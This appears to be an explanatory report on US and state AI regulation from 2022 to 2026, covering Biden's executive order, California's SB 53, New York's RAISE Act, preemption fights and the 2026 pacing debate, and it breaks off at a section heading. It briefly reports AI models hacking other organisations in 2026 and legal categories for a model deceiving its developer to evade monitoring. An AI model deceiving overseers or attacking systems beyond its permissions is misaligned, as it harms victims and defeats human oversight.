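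The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It set out five protections, none of them legally binding: safe and effective systems, protection from discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a person instead of an automated system. White House staff focused on AI used by landlords, hospitals and employers, and gave little attention to the possibility that a model might escape control.

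### From the Senate hearing to Bletchley

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, noted that Altman had once called superhuman machine intelligence a threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman talked about jobs in his answer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist also testifying, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear. Altman then said he feared the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

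The three witnesses agreed that Congress should act but disagreed on what it should regulate. Altman proposed an agency that would license the most capable models. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses instead, much as the Commission had proposed in 2021. Marcus wanted safety reviews before release, similar to those for medicines.

The White House moved faster. On 21 July seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised to test new models for dangers such as hacking, self-copying and help with biological weapons. They also promised to study bias and privacy. Most of the promises covered only models more powerful than those already on sale, and no agency had specific powers to enforce them. Their main effect was to supply wording that G7 officials and then EU negotiators borrowed.

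In September Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed "AI Insight Forums". Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Altman attended the first, along with union and civil-rights leaders. Critics objected that senators were taking advice largely from executives who stood to profit (Lazzaro, 2023, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*). Later sessions covered innovation, work, elections, privacy and "doomsday scenarios". Schumer included every framing, but mostly in separate sessions, so participants rarely had to choose between them.

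The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, then hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The declaration also mentioned fairness, bias and privacy, and it was not binding. In a speech in London that week, Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a wider meaning of "existential", asking whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not also existential for an older man.

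### Executive Order 14110

President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 two days before the summit opened. The order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), combined all three framings in 36 pages of the Federal Register.

The catastrophic-risk part depends on a definition. A "dual-use foundation model" is one "trained on broad data", with "at least tens of billions of parameters", that is useful in many contexts. It must also show, or be easy to modify to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. The order gives three examples:

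- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- "enabling powerful offensive cyber operations"
- allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation"

A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards, which is sensible because users often find ways around them.

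Biden told the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions that would trigger reporting. Until it did, companies had to report on any model trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". They had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests, including tests for self-replication. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. This addressed the objection about narrow models that Bas raised with EU negotiators the same month.

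Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report them. A cluster running nonstop at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

The main threshold targeted the next generation of models, and the only duty was to report. Biden based this duty on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and critics thought he was stretching the law. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September, but never finalized it.

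In the civil-rights sections, Biden wrote that his administration would not "tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage" people already denied equal opportunity, and he cited the Blueprint as a foundation. The sections mostly gave instructions to officials.

| Subject | Required action | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| Models above the threshold | Report training, security and test results | Companies |
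| Policing, sentencing and parole | Report on the use of AI within 365 days | Attorney general |
| Public benefits | Plan covering notice, checks for unjust denials and appeals to a person | Health secretary |
| Hiring by federal contractors | Guidance on discrimination within 365 days | Labor secretary |
| Tenant screening | Guidance on how housing law applies | Housing secretary |
| Bias in lending models | Encouragement to require checks | Two financial regulators |
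| Small AI businesses | Priority in some funding programmes | Small Business Administration |

The main new duty on AI developers thus came from the catastrophic-risk framing, partly because the president could apply a national-security statute to developers. Employers and landlords were already subject to civil-rights laws, but only Congress could extend those laws.

The humanist framing did better inside government. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test AI that affects people's rights, look for discrimination, notify people harmed by a decision and offer them human review. Agencies that could not comply by December generally had to stop using the system. These rules made the Blueprint's protections binding on federal agencies, but not on private companies or the courts.

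The administration increasingly combined safety with competition. The full title of the White House's 2024 national security memorandum, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also includes fostering AI's "safety, security, and trustworthiness". Researchers had suggested the 10^26 threshold as a way to identify dangerous models. In January 2025 officials reused it to protect the American lead, in a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

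### Who was advising Washington?

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. According to Lazzaro's summary, fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Schumer with AI legislation. Another, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Blumenthal. Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

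The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship of this kind with Open Philanthropy as its initial funder, defends the programme as a source of expertise that government lacks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* describes its aim in similar terms. The arrangement is legal, and scientific societies have sponsored fellows in Congress since the 1970s. Lazzaro's word "covertly" is too strong, because Open Philanthropy listed its $2,869,940 grant for a 2022 technology policy fellowship on its website, though voters would not learn from that listing who pays their senator's adviser.

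Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, made the more serious criticism in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He considers it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. The fellows' expertise does not answer this, because an expert can still have a conflict of interest. Senators could have addressed the objection by paying for technical staff themselves.

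The evidence of influence on Biden's order is stronger than that about the fellows. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, told staff in October 2023 that its analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner. Matheny had worked in Biden's White House, served on Schmidt's commission and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. He had reason to impress his staff, but he did have access to policymakers, and RAND was then studying whether chatbots could help to plan biological attacks.

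Still, seven companies had already agreed to test for many of the same dangers, and defence officials worried about biological weapons without a foundation's prompting. The fellows' presence in Congress did not bring about a licensing law either. If philanthropy tilted the debate, it did so against well-funded competition, since five large technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. Foundation money may still buy a different kind of influence, because fellows work inside congressional offices and don't have to request meetings as lobbyists do.

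### Why the Senate roadmap led to no general law

On 15 May 2024 Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young published their conclusions from the forums in a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. Its firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence AI spending, the figure from Schmidt's commission. On bias, jobs and catastrophic risk, the senators mostly encouraged committees to consider legislation. Civil-society groups, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a "shadow report" that asked for enforceable rules.

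The four senators could not turn the roadmap into a bill alone, because responsibility for AI is divided among committees that deal with commerce, the courts, defence and other subjects. Each committee had its own proposals. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley wanted licences for advanced models. A bipartisan group led by Mitt Romney wanted oversight limited to extreme risks. The Senate Commerce Committee approved several narrower bills in July, but none became law that year.

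Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Republicans controlled the House. In July 2024, during the election campaign, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation. Republicans who privately favoured some safety rules had little reason to help Democrats write similar rules into law.

The fate of a privacy bill that summer suggests that these obstacles were not limited to warnings about catastrophe. Legislators from both parties had backed the American Privacy Rights Act, which originally protected people against discrimination by algorithms. House negotiators removed that protection in June to win Republican support. Civil-rights groups withdrew their support, Republican leaders still objected to the rest of the bill, and the committee cancelled its vote.

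The framings made agreement harder because supporters of safety tests, civil-rights protections and light regulation wanted different laws. Few of them objected to research spending, so the senators could be specific about money but vague about duties. A bipartisan House task force led by Jay Obernolte took a similar position in December 2024, recommending that Congress regulate step by step and rely mainly on existing agencies.

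Biden's order therefore remained the broadest federal policy on AI, but a president could revoke it alone. Trump did so on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

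## What became of catastrophic-risk rules under President Trump and in the states?

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, according to the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). This ended the main federal duty of developers of the largest models, which was to report to the government.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to the Federal Register's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The only defect he named in AI systems was ideological bias. He told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. He also gave the budget office 60 days to revise its rules for the government's own use of AI. The April version still required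 tests, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" uses, but dropped the earlier instructions on algorithmic discrimination.

### Which dangers the White House still recognised

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration had set up the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. Lutnick said that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But his department told the centre to look for "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons, which the institute had also studied.

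The same dangers appear in the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, which came out on 23 July, five months after Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in Paris. Most of the plan is about innovation, data centres and exports, and officials wrote that AI was "far too important to smother in bureaucracy". Near the end, however, they warned that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future" and made recommendations on several such risks.

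| Danger | Recommended measure | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Tests of the strongest models in partnership with their developers | CAISI and other agencies |
| Pathogens made to order | Suppliers of synthetic DNA that screen orders and verify customers | Research institutions with federal funding |
| Models whose behaviour is hard to predict | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency |
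| AI-related attacks on critical infrastructure | A centre for sharing information about threats | Department of Homeland Security |
| Rivals with advanced AI | Stricter export controls, possibly with location checks on chips | Commerce Department |

Officials mostly described harm that enemies or criminals might do with AI. They treated controlling the AI itself as a research problem, and funded that research because unpredictable models are hard to use in defence. Military officials and safety researchers could therefore support the same DARPA programme for different reasons.

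People who worried about catastrophic risks were fairly pleased with the White House's AI Action Plan. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, listed the section on testing frontier models first. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* called the section's inclusion critical and noted that Biden's national security memorandum had a similar provision. The catastrophic-risk framing had survived the change of government, at least for risks that defence officials already recognised.

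But the plan placed no duty on AI developers, who would take part in the tests as partners. Officials asked for enforcement instead of "voluntary attestation" only for DNA screening, a requirement that would apply to biology laboratories. Rights-based concerns fared worse, as NIST was to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its AI risk framework.

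### California's veto

California legislators had tried to go much further in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and allowed the state attorney general to sue them. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

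Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to how the bill would work but did not reject its concern about catastrophic risk. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

His main complaint was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That is a sound criticism of relying on computation alone, but not a good reason to leave the large models unregulated. A better response would be to add certain small models to the bill, much as Biden had set a lower computing threshold for models trained on biological data.

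Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". The European Commission had reasoned the same way in 2021. This argument suits hiring software better than it suits weapons risks, because a person could get help with a weapon from an ordinary chatbot at home.

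Finally, Newsom wanted rules based on evidence, and he pointed to the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was writing. Eight months later the institute had been renamed, and the commerce secretary distrusted its old mission. Wiener had warned about relying on Washington, saying after the veto that companies building a very powerful technology "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

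The industry's interests probably mattered too. Newsom opened his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement".

### SB 53

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. Wiener based a new bill on their report, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after the veto.

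Legislators gave "catastrophic risk" a legal definition in the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). It is "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will help to cause "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

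- "providing expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

Legislators excluded information that people can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so Newsom accepted the measure he had criticised in 2024. Legislators took account of his worry about smaller firms by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those companies must:

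- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and state how far outsiders took part
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

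SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It neither requires companies to be able to shut a model down nor bans them from releasing a dangerous one. A company that writes a modest plan and follows it probably complies. The argument for this approach is that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so legislators would learn more from published plans and incident reports than from rules they might get wrong. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's concerns with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

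A gap in the reporting duty became important within a year. Loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. When OpenAI's models hacked another company in July 2026, nobody died, so a similar incident might not trigger a report in California. One category doesn't require casualties. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

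The threshold is also becoming outdated. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. If those totals include all the later stages of training, which California counts, some of the world's strongest models fall outside its definition. Newsom's doubts about relying on computation now look better founded than they did in 2024, though he had specialised models in mind and the models below the threshold are efficient general ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

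### New York and Colorado

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed changes that amounted to a complete rewrite, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), but legislative leaders won some concessions. She signed the bill that December on condition that legislators amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

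Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Most of them brought the act into line with SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but New York kept its own rules on incidents, penalties and disclosing who owns a developer. The state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, can write further rules. Legislators cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

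In both states, a Democratic governor accepted the catastrophic-risk framing but weakened the proposed rules. The two laws are now similar enough that a company can use one set of documents to meet most of the requirements of both.

Colorado's 2024 law started from the strand of the humanist framing concerned with present harms. It would have required developers of high-risk AI systems and businesses using them to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings, and legislators later postponed it.

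Trump's advisers disliked this law more than any other. Trump wrote in his December 2025 order that it might "force AI models to produce false results" to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. At its strongest, the objection is that some adjustments to equalise outcomes make a program's predictions less accurate. But the law required reasonable care, and a company can often reduce bias by fixing poor data, which makes predictions more accurate.

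xAI and the Justice Department sued. Colorado legislators rewrote the law before any court had ruled, and Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's case delays it. The duty to prevent discrimination is gone, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. From January a rejected applicant in Colorado should find out that software influenced the decision, but the AI law will not oblige the employer to check the software for bias. Older civil-rights laws still apply.

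### What state committees worried about

California and New York are unusual. In *Regulating AI* (2026), Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues searched all 50 states for AI committees set up by legislatures or governors. They found 31, of which 18 had published a report. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, including health and education. They also compared every risk the reports mentioned with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

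The committees gave benefits more attention than risks across the nine areas, and they identified no risks for agriculture. Their coverage differed most from the research literature on catastrophic risks and human agency.

| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
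| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% |

The last row is about human authorship, which only one committee mentioned as a risk. State officials shared the concern of researchers about biased decisions but neither of the larger worries about who is in control. Many recommended human oversight all the same. (Migineishvili and colleagues also give 13% for mass harm, but three reports out of 18 fits the 16% in their comparison table.)

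Migineishvili and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven. The research documents were chosen because they catalogue risks, while many committees had to advise on how the state could use AI. A committee planning a chatbot for drivers' licences, for example, has little reason to discuss bioweapons. Industry also had substantial input. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside contributors came from companies and three from civic groups.

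The reports are a poor guide to which catastrophic-risk laws would pass. The sample leaves out New York, and for California it includes a 2023 report on generative AI rather than the 2025 study that led to SB 53. The Illinois report is from 2024, before legislators there passed a frontier-model bill, SB 315, in May 2026. Laws on catastrophic risk came more from individual legislators such as Wiener, and the advocates and experts around them, than from a consensus among state officials.

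### The fight over preemption

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Senators from both parties wanted to keep state laws, especially those protecting children and those protecting musicians whose voices AI can copy. Three weeks later, in the Action Plan, the White House advised against sending AI funds to states with burdensome rules, but also against interfering with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation".

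Trump was less patient by November. He wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, recounts. On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which used four methods:

- **Lawsuits:** a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
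- **Money:** no leftover broadband funds for states with "onerous" AI laws, as far as federal law allows.
- **Agencies:** a possible federal disclosure standard, and a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws.
- **Legislation:** a draft bill that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI.

Trump argued that 50 different regimes make things harder for companies, "particularly for start-ups". This is a reasonable complaint about a law like Colorado's, which would have reached many small businesses, but it is weaker against California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Colorado was the only state he named. But he also wanted officials to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First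 Amendment, and opponents could use that argument against California's requirement that developers publish risk reports. Frontier safety was not on his list of subjects to leave to the states.

Hochul signed the RAISE Act the following week. Route Fifty reported that she wrote on X that Washington did not care about "protecting you from the harms of AI" but she did. The order may have made signing more attractive to her.

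None of the federal steps displaced a state law in court. The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules, as Broadband Breakfast reported. Colorado had replaced that law seven weeks earlier, and pressure from the lawsuits may have contributed to that decision.

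Congress moved towards a narrower kind of preemption. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan combined a three-year limit on state laws with federal duties on transparency, incidents, whistleblowers and independent verification. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

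On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only the most advanced models. Obernolte promised it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk" and keep the United States "the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws.

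The bill would also let the federal government restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that neither Biden's order nor SB 53 granted. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the responsible secretary would have to justify the restriction if the developer asked for a hearing, and the developer could go to court. Each violation could cost $10 million a day. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, so the bill would also limit the president's power.

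By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Companies would still face different rules in different states, which preemption was supposed to end. Supporters could answer that the states would at least have a common minimum. It would also be hard to decide which laws are stricter when one state demands faster reports and another demands more detailed ones.

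Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Trump could veto such a standard. In early December 2026, SB 53 was in force, the New York and Colorado laws were weeks from taking effect, and Congress had passed no law overriding any of them.

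### The argument over pacing

While Congress argued about disclosure, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked for something stronger. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026, they asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The FLI letter of 2023 had asked laboratories to stop for six months. The 2026 signatories wanted governments to be able to slow development, a more modest and probably more practical request, since no country will slow down without a way to check that others are doing the same.

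Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Amodei set out the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed a law with five main elements:

- compulsory risk assessments
- tests by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the laboratories
- government power to block risky training
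- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

The first two resemble California's SB 53, though that law lets a company decide how to use outside testers. The last two would go beyond anything in American law, because the government would act before a model existed or before its developer put it into use. Amodei opposes a general pause.

According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. He has a point, because evaluators and assessments cost a small laboratory proportionally more than they cost Anthropic, and a compulsory wait could protect the leading company's position. But the wait would apply to companies with much stronger models, so Anthropic would be among the first affected. The charge also doesn't explain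 why so many employees signed the July letter. Legislators could address much of Sacks's objection by exempting small developers, as California did. Sacks also had an interest in the matter, since he held the White House post that Trump's December 2025 order made jointly responsible for drafting a preemption bill.

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed a different approach, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise a limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes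 models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks. He still offered to work with OpenAI.

The dispute is partly about measurement, which has troubled this kind of rule since legislators first chose compute thresholds, and partly about who enforces the limit. A company risks its reputation if it breaks an agreement among laboratories, but it would break the law if it ignored the regulator Amodei proposes. Competitors that agree to hold back products might also need the government's permission under antitrust law.

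Trump's statements shifted that autumn. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026). In early November he said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

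These remarks are less contradictory than they sound. Apart from "hoax", they fit the 2025 Action Plan, in which the White House accepted that AI could be dangerous, assigned the problem to security agencies and avoided binding duties for developers. Choosing an intelligence chief to lead the new force follows the same pattern. The biggest change was that Trump began to speak of the danger, after AI companies admitted that summer that their own models had broken into other organisations.

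The public was much more worried about AI than President Trump was. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (November 2026) compares five surveys with that result and cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

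Such figures make it easier for politicians to support some kind of rule, but respondents were not asked to choose between published safety plans, a waiting period and a ban. Worry about AI also does not necessarily decide how people vote. According to Smith, AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign.

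## Which risks did each side write into binding rules, and which did neither?

By December 2026, legislators had adopted rules with fines for some of the dangers in this debate. They had left others to voluntary codes or not addressed them at all. In the table, "binding" means that someone must follow the rule now, "postponed" means that legislators have adopted the rule but it does not yet apply, and "general" means that a law covers the harm without mentioning AI.

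| Risk | EU | US federal law | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Binding duty to reduce systemic risk (Article 55); risk named only in the preamble and the voluntary Code | Voluntary tests; Biden's reporting duty repealed | Binding: California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Same as loss of control | Voluntary tests of models; weapons laws binding (general) | Binding: SB 53; RAISE Act from January 2027 |
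| Cyberattack | Same as loss of control | Voluntary tests of models; hacking law binding (general) | Binding: SB 53, if a model attacks without meaningful human oversight; RAISE Act from January 2027 |
| Manipulation | Binding: ban on manipulation that causes significant harm (Article 5) | Ban on deceptive business practices binding (general) | Binding in Texas: ban on AI meant to incite self-harm, violence or crime |
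| Discrimination | Postponed: high-risk duties, to December 2027 | Civil-rights laws binding (general); Biden's AI instructions repealed | Binding in Illinois for employers; Colorado's duty of care repealed |
| Biometric surveillance | Binding: four bans (Article 5); postponed: duties for other systems | Binding on federal agencies only | Binding in Illinois: consent for face scans by companies |
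| Deepfakes | Binding: labels (Article 50) and a ban on intimate images (Article 5) | Binding: Take It Down Act | Binding in nearly every state for sexual images |
| Job loss | Absent; postponed: duty to tell workers about high-risk AI | Notice of mass layoffs binding (general) | Absent; New York asks about automation in layoff notices |
| Environmental harm | Binding: record of a model's energy use; postponed: reports of serious damage | Absent; pollution laws binding (general) | Absent for models; some rules on data centres' power supply |
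| Concentration of power | Voluntary: an example to consider in the Code | Competition law binding (general) | Absent; SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster |
| Military use | Excluded (Article 2) | No general statute; internal Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Absent |

### Ten bans and eight high-risk areas

Article 5 of the AI Act now contains ten prohibitions, which legislators wrote in three batches. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, has the full wording.

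- **From the 2021 proposal:** harmful manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring, and live biometric identification by police in public places.
- **Added by 2024:** predicting that a person will commit a crime from their profile alone, building face databases by scraping images, inferring emotions at work or school, and inferring traits such as race or religion from biometric data.
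- **Added in 2026:** making intimate images of real people without consent, and making child sexual abuse material.

*Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) credits groups such as EDRi, Access Now and AlgorithmWatch with an important role in safeguarding fundamental rights. These groups had campaigned against crime prediction and emotion recognition for years, so the second batch of bans is some of the best evidence that the humanist framing changed the law.

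Most of the bans are narrower than their titles suggest. Manipulation is banned only if it leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". An app that tricks people into spending a few euros more would probably not be covered. Police may still use crime-prediction software to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts.

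Police may use live facial recognition to find missing people and certain victims, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate people suspected of listed serious crimes. They need approval from a judge or an independent authority, but in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

The 2026 bans cover general chatbots as well as apps built to make the banned images. A provider breaks the law if users can easily and repeatedly get such images from its system and it lacks reasonable safeguards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests data cleaning, filters and training a model to refuse. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

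High-risk uses are legal, but providers and users will have to meet conditions. Apart from AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, Annex III lists eight areas:

- **Biometrics:** remote identification and emotion recognition, where Article 5 does not ban them.
- **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.
- **Education:** admissions, grading and detecting cheating in tests.
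- **Employment:** recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring.
- **Essential services:** welfare, credit scores, life and health insurance, and emergency calls.
- **Policing:** assessing evidence and the risk that someone will reoffend.
- **Migration:** visa and asylum applications, and risk assessments of travellers.
- **Courts and elections:** helping judges apply the law, and influencing how people vote.

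Companies may find it hard to tell whether their systems are on this list. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (Al-Maamari, 2025) cites a study of more than 100 AI systems in which 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% could not be clearly classified.

### Rights assessments and the military exclusion

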